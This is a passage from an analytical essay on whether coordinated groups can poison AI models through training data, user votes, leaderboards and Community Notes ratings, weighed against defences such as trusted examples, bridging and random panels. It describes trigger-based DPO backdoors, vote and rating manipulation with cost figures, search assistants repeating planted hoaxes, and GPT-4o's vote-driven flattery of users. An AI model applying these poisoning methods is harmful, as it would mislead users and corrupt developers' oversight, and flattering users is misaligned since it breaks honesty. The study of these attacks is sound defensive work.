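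In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) gave the attacker still more control. They rewrote the preferred answers in 3% of comparisons to mention a name such as Tesla or Trump, and added an everyday question to the prompts as a trigger. Across 22 models trained with DPO, the average increase in mentions ranged from less than one percentage point to 82 points. Larger models were more resistant in some model families and less resistant in others, so one model's result doesn't reliably predict another's.

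The paper reports that the logarithm of the frequency of mentions rises in a straight line with the poisoned share, and concludes that even minimal poisoning can greatly change a model. The fitted formula for mentions of Tesla by Llama-3-8B is

ln(frequency) = 143.37c − 7.41.

It doesn't support that conclusion for very small shares:

| Poisoned share of comparisons | Predicted share of answers that mention Tesla |
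|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06% |
| 0.1% | 0.07% |
| 1% | 0.25% |
| 3% | 4.5% |
| 5% | 79% |

The measured increase at 3% was 5.6 points, close to the prediction. For Qwen-1.5-14B, the corresponding formula predicts about 6% at the same share, but the measured increase was 65 points. These curves are therefore only rough guides.

The choice of trigger made a large difference. In Llama-3-8B, using "please" as the trigger raised mentions of Tesla by 7 points, while using an out-of-place command word raised them by 97. This fits the theory of collective action, in which a smaller collective is enough if its signal is rarer. "Please" is a common signal, since many honest prompts contain it, and few of their answers mention Tesla.

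Fu and colleagues also tested attacks that swapped the preferred and rejected answers. Robust DPO, which corrects for random errors, gave almost no protection. The average damage was 28.6 points, compared with 30.0 for ordinary DPO.

A political collective might want the subject of a prompt to act as the trigger. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes a similar test, in which 10% of the DPO pairs trained models to express a negative view when a prompt was about AI. The models learned to assign a higher probability to the negative answers in the training pairs, but this carried over only partly to their answers to new prompts, much as Hillel and colleagues found with false facts.

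### When the number of votes must grow with the dataset

*Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who adds invented comparisons to make training produce a chosen model. The attacker knows the whole dataset and can construct any pair of answers. The paper proves that, for both RLHF and DPO, a number of added comparisons proportional to the size of the clean dataset is enough. Yang and colleagues describe this as proof that an attacker needs that many, but it is an upper bound, and a better attack might need fewer.

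The paper also gives a lower bound for DPO. If we ignore a small tolerance, the attacker must add at least

λD²/0.28 − n

comparisons. Here n is the number of clean comparisons, D is the distance between the parameters of the starting model and the target, and λ is the strength of a penalty on moving away from the starting parameters. With λ = 1 and D = 10, the attacker needs at least 260 comparisons if there are 100 clean ones. Once there are about 360 clean ones, the bound falls to zero and no longer rules anything out. The theory therefore doesn't prove that large preference datasets are safe.

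Yang and colleagues call their label-flipping attack efficient because their algorithms find suitable labels quickly, which doesn't mean a few flips can produce any model. In their tests on real preference data, they flipped 7 labels out of 50 (14%) and 10 out of 401 (2.5%). They chose the flips first and defined the target by their effect, so a solution was guaranteed to exist. For an arbitrary target, there may be none.

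As with poisoned text in pretraining, extra honest data weaken an attack when they concern the same question. This is why 100 poisoned votes could still work among 10,000 unrelated ones in the financial-news test, while an attack may need thousands of votes if the honest votes all oppose it.

### How uncoordinated votes helped to change ChatGPT

OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o shows how user votes can change a real product. According to OpenAI, it finished releasing the update on Friday, 25 April 2025. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and late that night OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

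OpenAI says the new reward from thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

Users' reactions also influenced the decision to release the model. Before launch, OpenAI tried it on a small number of users and saw good results in their votes, their choices between answers and how they used the product. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and went ahead with the release.

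A collective could therefore affect both the training and the trial used to decide whether to release the resulting model. If the developer picks trial users at random, members should make up about the same share of the trial as of all users, though they may vote more often. Their share could be larger in a trial of volunteers, because a collective could ask its members to sign up. After the episode, OpenAI planned an additional test phase that users could choose to join.

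The flattery affected conversations on every subject, which helps explain why OpenAI noticed it within days. A slant on a border dispute would appear in far fewer conversations, and members of the collective would approve of it. The episode is good evidence that votes can shift a product's general manner, but weaker evidence that a campaign could change its answers on one topic.

### Votes on public leaderboards

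Visitors to public leaderboards see answers from two unnamed models and choose the better one. A developer may use the resulting rankings to decide which version to release, so these votes can matter even if they aren't used in training. Such rankings often use a scale on which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning a comparison.

If a model has won 5,000 of its 10,000 comparisons and its opponents' scores stay fixed, about 150 extra wins would raise its score by 5 points, and about 300 would raise it by 10. A new model with the same win rate but only 1,000 comparisons would need about 15 extra wins to gain 5 points. Gains of this size could change the order of models with nearly equal scores.

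Members also have to encounter the model and recognize it. If a leaderboard pairs 200 models at random, each one appears in 1% of comparisons. A collective of 1,000 members would need about 15,000 comparisons, or 15 per member, to cast 150 useful votes. Mistakes in recognizing the model would raise the number of comparisons needed.

### Models that keep learning from users

Each of the poisoning experiments above trained a model on a fixed set of votes. A deployed model can go through many rounds of training, and each new version generates the answers that users rate for the next round. At the five-hour pace Cursor has described for its coding model, there would be more than 30 rounds a week.

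In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, a campaign starts slowly. Suppose the model gives the collective's preferred answer with probability p, and that answer always earns the same extra reward. The logarithm of its odds then rises at a rate proportional to

p(1 − p).

The expected update from each round of feedback is about 0.01 when the model gives the target answer 1% of the time and 0.25 when it gives it 50% of the time, because users can reward an answer only when the model gives it. Moving from 1% to 10% takes about seven times as many rounds as moving from 10% to 50%. A campaign could therefore look like a failure for weeks and then change the model's answers quickly.

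Members can speed up the early rounds by writing prompts that make the desired answer more likely, as the random choice did in Hillel and colleagues' experiment. But the effect must carry over to the questions that other people ask. On popular subjects, more honest users see the distorted answer as it becomes more common, and they can vote against it. On an obscure subject, hardly anyone else may see the answer before the next round.

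### What model judges miss

A developer could avoid distorted votes by having another model rate the answers, but would lose information that only users supply. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested this with written feedback from 1,000 real conversations, in addition to the planted errors described earlier. With users' comments, a larger model fixed 89% of the problems, up from 70%, and a smaller model fixed 53%, up from 26%.

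When only the revision made with feedback fixed the problem, the model judge preferred that revision in 34% of cases for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. These figures are less certain than those for planted errors, because a model decided whether each problem had been fixed, and it agreed only weakly with a human on the real conversations. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.24 for the real conversations and 0.81 for planted errors.

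The team also found that a model is a worse judge of problems it can't solve. It had the larger model compare pairs of the smaller model's revisions, where only one revision in each pair had fixed a planted error. The larger model chose correctly 87.7% of the time when it could fix the error without feedback, but 72.2% when it needed the user's comment. Model judges are therefore weakest where users know something that the model doesn't. These results concern written comments, which often explain what is wrong. A thumbs-down contains much less information, so a developer might lose less by replacing votes with model judgments than by ignoring what users write.

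## What can replace an honest majority of raters?

When honest raters are in the minority, no calculation based on the ratings alone can recover their view. The developer has to add something beyond the ratings, such as a few answers it has checked itself, a record of which raters usually disagree with one another, or control over who rates. Checked answers work well for facts. On political questions, a developer can do more by requiring agreement between opposing camps or by choosing raters at random, but a large coordinated group can still block agreement and will make up part of a random panel.

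### How a dishonest majority can hide

Without an honest majority of raters, a developer needs some ratings of its own. Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016) show why in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, using the following construction. Suppose 100 people rate a long list of answers, and 40 of them are honest. Another 40 copy the honest raters' behaviour exactly, including how often they make mistakes, but apply it to a shuffled list, so the ratings that honest people give to answer 1 go to answer 57, and so on. The developer sees two equally consistent groups of 40, and further ratings from them would never show which group is honest. Weighing votes by estimated reliability, as in the Dawid–Skene model, doesn't help, because both groups have the same statistics. If only 10% of raters were honest, the rest could form nine such copies, leaving the developer with ten equally plausible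 rankings.

A real collective would struggle to copy honest behaviour this closely, because its members can't see other people's votes. But two sincere political camps can produce a very similar pattern of votes without trying, because each is consistent within itself and ranks the answers differently from the other.

### A short list of answers and a few trusted examples

Charikar and colleagues describe two ways around the symmetry. One is list-decodable learning, in which the algorithm returns several answers and guarantees that at least one is close to the truth. This works because bad data that resemble honest data can't move the answer far, and bad data that look very different form a separate cluster, which adds another answer to the list. The list stays short because, if a share h of the data is honest, the dataset has room for only about 1/h separate clusters as large as the honest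 one.

For an average in many dimensions, where honest data have a standard deviation of at most σ in every direction, the error of the best entry is at most of order

σ√(ln(2/h)/h).

The proof allows up to 2/h entries. Ignoring constants, this gives:

| Honest share | Longest list | Guaranteed error of the best entry | Lower limit for any method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 5 | 2.0σ | 1.0σ |
| 10% | 20 | 5.5σ | 1.5σ |
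| 1% | 200 | 23σ | 2.1σ |

The last column comes from a lower bound of order σ√ln(1/h), which holds even if the honest data follow a bell curve. Charikar and colleagues don't know where the best achievable error lies between the two columns. Once the honest share reaches 51%, a single answer is enough.

The other option is semi-verified learning, in which the developer uses a few trusted examples to choose from the list. The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the list's length, so a list of 20 takes about four or five, again ignoring constants. A trusted example may differ from the true average in thousands of small ways, but along the line between two candidates on the list it typically deviates by no more than σ, which is enough to distinguish them if they are several σ apart.

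Most of the accuracy still comes from the untrusted data. With 10,000 dimensions and an honest share of 10%, a developer who averaged only trusted examples would need about 330 of them to match the 5.5σ error in the table.

### Finding good answers with a few checks

Steinhardt and colleagues applied the idea to ratings. In their setting, each person rates a random selection of items, and the developer also rates a few. The aim is to find the best items, such as the top 10%. Dishonest raters may collude and may know how the honest ones behave.

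Two people who each rate a small part of a huge collection will probably have no items in common, so the algorithm can't compare them directly. Instead it fills in a table with a row for each rater and a column for each item, where a high entry means that the item is probably among that rater's favourites. It looks for the table that best fits the recorded ratings under two constraints. Each row may contain only a limited number of favourites, which stops a spammer from gaining influence by praising half of the items. The table must also have a low nuclear norm, a measure of complexity that tends to be small when many rows follow the same few patterns. Honest raters broadly agree, so their rows should be nearly identical, and the algorithm can use this shared pattern to fill the gaps in each person's ratings.

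The developer then scores every row against its own ratings, averages the best-scoring fraction h of rows, and converts the average into a list of items. It does its own rating last, so the collective can't adapt to it.

Let β be the share of items the developer wants and ε the acceptable loss of average quality on a scale from 0 to 1. If there are as many raters as items, the method succeeds with 99% probability when each rater supplies on the order of

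1/(βh³ε⁴)

ratings and the developer supplies on the order of

ln(1/(hβε))/(βε²).

Neither number depends on the size of the crowd. A platform with a hundred million raters needs no more checks than one with ten million. But the numbers themselves are large. With an honest share of 0.4 and the top 10% of items as the target, ignoring constants, they are:

| Acceptable loss (ε) | Checks by the developer | Ratings per rater, as proved | Ratings per rater, if a conjecture holds |
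|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5,500 | 1.6 million | 900 |
| 0.2 | 1,200 | 98,000 | 230 |

A developer could easily do 5,500 checks, but at ten seconds per rating, 1.6 million ratings would take each person more than two years of full-time work. The platform would also need at least 1.6 million raters and at least 1.6 million items, since each person would have to rate that many different items.

Steinhardt and colleagues think their bound on the raters' work is probably loose. They hope a tighter formula is correct, by analogy with results on finding communities in networks, but they haven't proved it. The last column uses this formula, which would reduce each person's work to about two and a half hours.

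Honest raters can give different scores from the developer, and some can be harsher than others, provided they rank the items in roughly the same order. But if an honest rater's yes-or-no judgement matches the developer's only 60% of the time, the guaranteed loss triples, and bringing it back down takes 81 times as many ratings.

### Removing a hostile majority

A developer needs to do far less work if it can send the same item to several people and honest raters rarely make mistakes. In *Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd*, Zeng and Shen (2023) assume that up to a fraction 1 − h of raters are adversaries, that each honest rater is wrong on any item with probability at most η, and that the developer can consult an expert who is always right. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", meaning the trained classifier's error rate is very likely to be below a chosen level.

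Suppose 40% of raters are honest and are wrong 2% of the time. A wrong answer can get at most 60.8% of the votes, from all the adversaries and the few honest raters who make a mistake, so any answer with more support must be right. If neither answer has that much, the developer asks the expert and removes everyone who was wrong. At least 39.2% of raters leave, almost all of them adversaries, and honest raters then make up about 64% of the rest. Adversaries therefore must either vote honestly or expose themselves.

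Zeng and Shen prove that a strategy of this kind works even when 80% of raters are hostile. The number of expert checks depends on h but not on the size of the dataset, and the number of ratings is only a constant multiple of what a perfectly honest crowd would need. But the proof requires η to be below h/16, which is 2.5% when 40% of raters are honest and 1.25% when 20% are. Honest people disagree far more than this about most political questions, so the developer would remove many of them along with the collective.

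This guarantee, like those for preference learning, limits only the average error, so the classifier could still be wrong about every item on a rare subject such as a border dispute.

### Whose examples count as trusted?

Trusted examples are most useful when the crowd is wrong about something an expert can look up. Zeng and Shen cite a survey question that asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. More than 60% of respondents confidently said yes, but the capital is Harrisburg. Anyone can check this in seconds, and people of every political view would accept the answer.

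Some questions, such as the right level of the minimum wage, have no answer that anyone can look up. In *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) say the same of the quality of notes that users attach to misleading posts. It has no ground truth, they say, and anyone who tries to label notes as true or false will probably be criticized by at least one political camp.

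Suppose 35% of raters sincerely favour a higher minimum wage, 25% sincerely oppose it, and 40% belong to a collective that wants the chatbot to call the whole subject a fraud. A list-decodable method might return one answer for each group. If the developer then chose among them using examples written by its own staff, it would probably reject the collective's answer, but it would also reject the answer of whichever sincere group its staff disagreed with. Steinhardt and colleagues define reliable raters as people who rank items much as the developer does. That definition makes sense for grading homework, but on political questions it counts people who disagree with the developer as unreliable.

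A developer can limit trusted examples to the factual parts of a dispute, such as the current minimum wage or the number of people who died in a border clash. This would catch a collective that promotes false numbers, but not one whose members get the facts right and distort only their votes on tone and emphasis. For those votes, the developer has to rely on a procedure that both camps might accept.

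### Requiring agreement across camps

Bridging is one such procedure. It gives credit to content liked by people who usually disagree. The best-known example is Community Notes on X. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). *Birdwatch* (2022), named after the program's original name, set out the design. X publishes the code and the ratings, so outside researchers can study the system in detail.

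The core of the algorithm predicts each rating as

μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤfₙ.

Here μ is the average level of all ratings, and iᵤ is how generous the rater is. The viewpoints of the rater and the note are fᵤ and fₙ. Their product is positive when both are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. The remaining term, iₙ, is the note's helpfulness. The algorithm learns the viewpoints from patterns of agreement in past ratings, without labels for who is on the left or the right. A note normally appears to the public only if its helpfulness reaches 0.40 and its viewpoint lies between −0.5 and 0.5.

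Once the raters' viewpoints are known, scoring a note means drawing a straight line through its ratings, with viewpoint on the horizontal axis. The slope is the note's viewpoint. The note's helpfulness is the height of the line at the neutral point, after subtracting the average level and the raters' generosity. Suppose everyone in a camp at −0.5 gives a note 0 and everyone in a camp at 0.5 gives it 1. The height at the neutral point is then 0.5, whether the second camp has ten raters or ten thousand. It reaches 1 only if both camps give the note 1.

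If only one camp rates a note, the ratings alone can't separate the note's helpfulness from its appeal to that camp's viewpoint. The algorithm then relies on penalties that keep its estimates of both small. The penalty on helpfulness is five times as strong as the one on viewpoint, so the algorithm attributes one-sided support mostly to shared viewpoint.

Every note needs support from both camps, so a political collective that belongs to one camp can't publish a note just by outnumbering everyone else. This improves on majority voting, but it also makes it easier for a collective to block notes than to promote them.

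### Blocking notes and faking agreement

In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran X's open code on simulated data in which 10,750 people rated 20,000 notes. Some raters coordinated to mark helpful notes from one side as unhelpful and rated everything else honestly. When these raters made up about 20% of the total, the algorithm published none of the helpful notes they targeted, while notes from the other side were unaffected. If honest raters were also polarized or chose which notes to rate according to their politics, as few as 5% of raters coordinating could block 90% of the targeted notes.

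X's algorithm filters out raters who match the final verdict on fewer than two thirds of notes. In a related simulation, where bad raters opposed helpful notes from both sides, the filter removed most of them while they were rare. It stopped working when they reached about 12% of raters, because by then they had shifted the verdicts enough to look reliable.

Something similar may have happened on X itself. CJR's *Get Noted* (2025) describes a Telegram channel that asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to mark a note on one of its X posts as unhelpful. The note had earned a "helpful" rating within about three hours and lost it after about a day. The journalists found at least 20 similar appeals by this channel and another, but they don't show that the appeal caused the note to lose its rating. Notes can also lose that status as ordinary ratings accumulate.

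To promote a bad note, a group must look as if its members come from both camps. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a study by Stanford researchers and X's team, estimated that a group could push up to 10.7% of notes with below-median scores and at least ten ratings over the threshold by adding fewer than ten ratings to each. At about $3 a month per account, this would cost roughly $30 a note. None of the notes that raters had clearly judged unhelpful could be pushed over the threshold so cheaply.

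These numbers cover only the core formula. X also looks for accounts that rate alike, checks the score without the most active raters, and requires helpful ratings from each side to outnumber unhelpful ones by at least four. A collective of real users would not have to pay for accounts, but members who shared a strong political view would have to spend time rating against it to look diverse. Newcomers may be able to influence scores more easily. Goyal and colleagues point out that the algorithm treats people as neutral until they have rated enough notes to reveal a viewpoint, and that apparently neutral raters have the most influence on a note's score.

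Goyal and colleagues propose weighting each rater by how closely their ratings follow a note's estimated quality after removing the effect of political alignment. On 45 million real ratings, this method needed 26–40% fewer ratings to match the accuracy of the existing formula. It also reduced the damage from simulated attacks. But it estimates quality from everyone's ratings, so a collective large enough to shift those estimates could earn high weights, much as bad raters overcame X's filter in the simulation.

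In *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* (2026), the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, advised the company against initially launching its version of Community Notes in countries with a history of large disinformation networks. It also criticized the use of a single scale for political disagreement. Where people divide by religion, language or caste as well as by party, notes that offend a minority could pass because the larger groups agree on them.

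### The price in coverage

Most notes never get enough agreement to appear. Between January 2021 and January 2025, X published 8.3% of notes, after an average delay of 26 hours. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) found that 10.7% of notes written between November 2025 and August 2026 were published (91,670 of 857,256). In simulations by Truong and colleagues, the algorithm held back more than 40% of helpful notes under realistic conditions, even when every rater was honest.

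Some notes fail because the camps disagree, but many fail because they get too few ratings. The penalty on helpfulness works as if every note started with about nine ratings of zero. A note with ten real ratings therefore needs an average of 0.76, after adjusting for the raters' generosity and viewpoint, to reach the threshold of 0.40. A note with 100 ratings needs only 0.44. Laprevotte examined about 530,000 notes that had failed only the helpfulness test and estimated that a third would pass if they kept getting ratings of the same quality. Most of these notes stopped getting ratings within three days.

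Lowering the threshold for publication makes it easier to promote notes. Laprevotte tested an additional rule that publishes a note if its support is at least as strong and broad as that of five notes X has already published. The rule would have increased the number of published notes by 39%. It also reduced the share of targeted notes that one established account could suppress from 24.4% to 5.6%, but raised the share that five accounts could promote from 4.0% to 17.7%.

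Low coverage would be a bigger problem for a chatbot than for X, which can leave a post without a note. A user who asks a chatbot about the minimum wage expects an answer. A developer that trained only on answers both camps liked would have little to train on for the most divisive questions, so the model would keep whatever slant it already had. Bridging also needs several people's ratings of the same answer and a linked history of each person's votes, which live chatbot feedback often lacks.

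### Choosing the raters

In open rating systems, a collective gains most of its power by deciding what to rate and how often. A developer can remove this power by choosing raters at random. The collective in an earlier example made up 1% of users but cast half of all ratings. It would have about ten members in a random panel of 1,000 users.

X now uses this idea to check its bridging scores. It asks randomly chosen contributors to rate a note, recalculates the score from these requested ratings alone, and withholds the note if the two scores differ too much. Selvam and colleagues calculate that if X samples 1% of contributors, an attacker needs 100 times as many accounts to get the same number into the sample, which would raise the cost per note from about $30 to about $3,000. A popular campaign could avoid this cost by asking thousands of supporters to sign up as contributors, but each of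 them would have only a small chance of being asked to rate the note the campaign was targeting.

A random panel has about the same share of the collective's members as the population, so it doesn't replace an honest majority if the population has none. Members of a collective may also accept invitations far more often than other users, which would make the panel less random. A developer can reduce this effect by paying people to take part, keeping the subject secret until they accept, and following up with those who don't reply. Panelists can still exaggerate their views, so the developer would also need to combine votes in a way that gives them little to gain from exaggerating, such as taking the median.

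Sampled raters can also test other methods. Laprevotte used them to judge published notes because people who choose what to rate tend to have strong views on the subject. The sampled raters' ratings were favourable 92% of the time for notes that both X's system and the additional rule would publish, and about 86% of the time for notes that only one of the two would publish. Laprevotte could therefore tell that the notes added by the rule were about as good as those chosen only by X's system, without asking anyone to decide what was true.

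Paid panels give the developer even more control. The developer can check identities, assign every comparison, include trusted examples, and have several people judge the same answer. It can also recruit equal numbers from each political camp. Goyal and colleagues cite evidence that politically balanced groups of ordinary people identify misinformation about as accurately as professional fact-checkers. In CJR's report, Isabel Holmes of the Center for Countering Digital Hate argued that X should use a smaller group of vetted contributors and pay people for moderation work.

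A large AI company can afford to pay a panel of raters. Selvam and colleagues value ten seconds of a rater's time at about $0.05, based on California's minimum wage. If comparing two chatbot answers takes a minute, five ratings on each of a million comparisons would cost about $1.5 million. The larger drawback is that the company chooses the panel, and people who apply for rating work may differ from its users in age, education or politics. Balancing the panel politically also depends on what applicants say about their politics, and members of a collective can lie about that too. But they would have to get hired first, and then couldn't choose which answers to judge.

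## Can large numbers of people coordinate well enough?

One person can sometimes change an answer that a chatbot looks up on the web, and a few hundred people could write enough to plant a rare phrase in a model. Changing a model's answers about a widely discussed subject could take millions of people. The largest poisoning campaign described below has about 46,000 members, and its best-known success changed a search summary rather than a trained model.

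### What real campaigns have achieved

The oldest well-known case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016 and designed to learn from conversations. Within a day, users got it to post racist messages, and Microsoft withdrew it and blamed a coordinated attack. Many of the worst posts came from users telling Tay to repeat their words, which required no learning. Tay also wrote some offensive messages without that command, but outsiders can't tell whether it had learned them from users.

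Artists have tried to poison training directly. In January 2024, University of Chicago researchers released Nightshade, a tool that makes barely noticeable changes to images so that image generators trained on them learn to connect a word with the wrong picture. In the researchers' tests, fewer than 100 altered images could corrupt a model's response to one prompt. These were laboratory tests, so they can't show how many altered images commercial developers have collected or how many got past their filters.

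Landymore (2026) reports in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* that the organizers of Poison Fountain, which began in January 2026, consider machine intelligence a threat to humanity and want to damage it. They ask website owners to hide links that lead AI companies' crawlers to a supply of faulty code. One of them told The Register that the members work for major American AI companies. Landymore doubted that many sites would take part or that AI companies would have much trouble filtering out the code.

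Participants in this design only have to add a link. But the aim is general damage, which depends on the share of bad text in the whole corpus. To reach 0.1% of ten trillion tokens, crawlers would have to collect ten billion tokens of faulty code, and the filters would have to keep them all. Code is also easier to check than opinions, because a developer can run it. OpenAI's crawl for GPT-6 Astra continued until about May 2026, so it could have picked up some of this material. Only OpenAI could tell whether any of it remained in the training data.

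Another reason for doubt, raised by a commenter in the Hacker News discussion *Poison Fountain*, is that much recent progress in AI comes from reinforcement learning and better ways of running models, which poisoned web text wouldn't affect. This is a fair point about models' general ability, but reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained model, and some planted behaviours have survived later training in experiments.

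### A false death and a hot-dog contest

The Reddit forum r/poisonai, started in January 2026, has had a more visible success. Its members post invented stories, hoping that AI systems will repeat them. Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* described the forum as practically an inside joke and gave its size as 45,000 subscribers. It had 46,000 by 19 August, according to *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (Gray, 2026), so it seems to have grown little over the summer.

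In one of the forum's stories, Donald Trump died of rabies on 7 June 2026 after JD Vance bit him. By 25 June, DuckDuckGo's Search Assist, which writes short answers to search queries, was presenting this as fact. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026), the answer cited an unrelated ABC News report and a false article on WKNA49, a site that had picked up the story. DuckDuckGo corrected the answer and said someone had "deliberately tricked" the feature.

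All of this suggests that the answer came from a web lookup rather than from training on the posts. DuckDuckGo uses models from other companies, including Anthropic, Mistral and OpenAI (Dellinger, 2026, *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died*). Eighteen days would be a very short time for one of these companies to collect the posts, train a model on them and release it. The answer also listed web pages as its sources.

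Before the hoax, news sites had no reason to publish articles saying that Trump hadn't died of rabies. So the false story could succeed despite his fame: it had almost no competition on that narrow question, much like a rare phrase in training data.

One person can achieve the same thing. In February 2026, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain spent 20 minutes writing an article for his own website that ranked him first among technology reporters at eating hot dogs, based on a championship that doesn't exist. According to his account, quoted in *Poisoning AI Training Data* (Schneier, 2026), ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and the AI answers in Google Search were repeating the claim within 24 hours, though Claude wasn't fooled. Some of the chatbots noted that the article might be a joke. After Germain added that it wasn't satire, they seemed to take it more seriously for a while. A day is too short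 for the article to have entered training, so despite Schneier's title, the chatbots almost certainly looked it up in this case too.

404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* describes research in which text in a single comment could make AI agents produce spam or scams. According to the researchers' summary, also on 404 Media, 13 words were enough to do this fairly consistently. A large group of people therefore adds little when the target is answers that AI looks up for obscure questions.

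### Evidence of an effect on training

Robbie Fordyce, a media researcher at Monash University, told Gray that poisoning is quite effective and that people don't have to publish much on a topic to influence how an AI system presents it. The rabies and hot-dog stories support this for cases when AI systems look up information, but they aren't evidence about training. Fordyce also thinks developers will tolerate some poison because they are running short of human writing and Reddit has a lot of it. A model can still learn grammar and jargon from a false story.

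He expects the effects of poisoning to become harder to measure because people already publish so much false material. The security company Vectra AI's *Data poisoning* gives no figure for how often poisoning happens, because the company found none in the analyst reports and surveys it checked. Vectra sells protection against such attacks, so it had an incentive to quote a figure.

If a later model repeated the rabies story with web search switched off, that would be good evidence that the campaign had reached the training data. Failure to repeat it would be harder to interpret, because many news sites have since reported that the story is false, and future models will probably train on those reports too.

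Some sceptics doubt the purpose of these campaigns more than their technique. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* says the movement hopes AI models will become too unreliable to trust. Wilkowski (2026), in *AI poisoning*, accepts that models are easy to fool. His example is an invented cat in a top hat that, according to Google's AI answers, spoke Cantonese. But he finds it hard to see such tricks as resistance to the exploitation of creative work or to the flood of machine-made text. The DuckDuckGo case supports him to some extent, since the company fixed the answer and kept the feature. The case worked better as publicity, which may have been the aim. Schurter (2026), in *Suchmaschinen-KI behauptet, Trump sei an Tollwut gestorben*, describes the incident as sabotage by Reddit users who wanted to draw attention to AI's problems.

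### Why supporters may not take part

A campaign that needs many people has to overcome free-riding, which the economist Mancur Olson analysed in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). If a campaign forces an AI company to change, every supporter benefits, including those who did nothing. Suppose success is worth v to a supporter, taking part costs her k, and her contribution raises the chance of success by q. If she cares only about the result, she takes part when

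qv > k.

If a campaign needs 12 million people and each adds equally to its chance of success, then q, the amount each person adds, is one in 12 million. If taking part costs a person $10, success would have to be worth more than $120 million to her to justify joining. If the campaign needs only 250 people, success would have to be worth more than $2,500 to her.

People vote and march despite this arithmetic, often because they enjoy it or feel they should. Members of r/poisonai can enjoy taking part too, by writing silly posts that make each other laugh. Rating a chatbot's answers every evening for a month is duller, and because ratings aren't public like posts, an organizer can't easily check who did it.

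The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found that small groups of similar people manage shared resources better, especially if they can punish members who don't cooperate. A campaign of millions of strangers has none of these advantages.

### When members get the instructions wrong

People who do take part may still make mistakes. *Sync or Sink* extends the collective-action theorem to this case. Let c₁ be the share of the data from members who follow the plan, c₂ the share from members who get it wrong, and c their total. As before, ξ is how common the signal is in honest data and Δ is how far the target label trails there. For an ideal classifier, success is at least

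S ≥ 1 − ((1 − c)/c₁) · Δ · ξ − (c₂/c₁) · D · ω.

The last term is new. Here ω is the share of mistaken contributions that still contain the correct signal, and D is how far the target label trails among them. For the rare phrase in the earlier example (ξ = 0.001, Δ = 1) and a collective with 1% of the data, the guarantee depends heavily on the kind of mistake:

| Members who make a mistake | Guaranteed success if they use a different phrase | Guaranteed success if they use the right phrase with one wrong label |
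|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% |
| 10% | 89% | 78% |
| 40% | 84% | 17% |

In theory, a member who gets the phrase wrong contributes nothing to the attack, while one who attaches the wrong label to the correct phrase weakens it.

The experiments used the same résumé data as the original study, with 20,000 résumés for training. Members had to insert a particular character every 20 words as a signal and change the label to a chosen occupation. When half a percent of people took part and all of them followed the instructions correctly, the classifier almost always gave the chosen label to résumés with the signal. With enough mistakes in both the character and the label, the success rate fell below 60%. Mistakes in the character alone did much less damage with a group of that size. Putting the right character in the wrong places did less damage than using a wrong character.

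A collective of 0.25% in which 10% of members made mistakes did better than one of 0.5% in which 40% did, even though the smaller group had about 45 correct résumés and the larger one about 60. The mistaken résumés must therefore have done active harm. One likely reason is that the model treated some of the wrong characters as similar to the right one, and so learned to connect the signal with random labels.

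Still, errors in the character made little difference when participation was higher. The experiments covered only a small text classifier. The mistakes were also independent, but in a real campaign thousands of people might copy the same wrong instruction from one popular post.

### Several collectives at once

A large political movement is rarely a single group, and its opponents can organize too. Companies already compete for influence over the same sources. In 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, the moderators of r/Biohackers complain that businesses use their forum to influence AI search answers. Fordyce points out that such marketing works much like poisoning.

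In *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives*, Karan, Karahalios and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when two groups alter the same résumé data. Each group could control the classifier's prediction nearly 100% of the time when it acted alone. When both acted, success could fall to about 25%, even though they used different characters and wanted different labels. The tokenizer, which splits text into units for the model, treated the two rare characters as identical. This appears to have caused the drop, because the groups were unknowingly using the same signal to promote different labels. When the groups used more ordinary characters, the second group didn't cause such a drop and sometimes helped the first. Groups that used different characters to promote the same label didn't noticeably interfere with each other.

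The team also simulated groups of 10 to 50 people who changed their ratings on a film recommender. Two groups that promoted different films helped each other, as did two groups that tried to push different films down. A group that promoted some films and a group that tried to push others down hindered each other. A group's size mattered much more than how similar its members' tastes were.

Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, derived a guarantee for any number of groups. For an ideal classifier, competition lowers a group's guaranteed success by

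(rivals' share of the data / group's own share) × overlap,

where overlap is the largest share of any other group's contributions that contain this group's signal. If rivals control half as much data as the group does and the overlap is 50%, the guarantee falls by 25 percentage points. If they control as much data as the group and always use its signal, nothing remains of it. Groups with the same target don't count as rivals.

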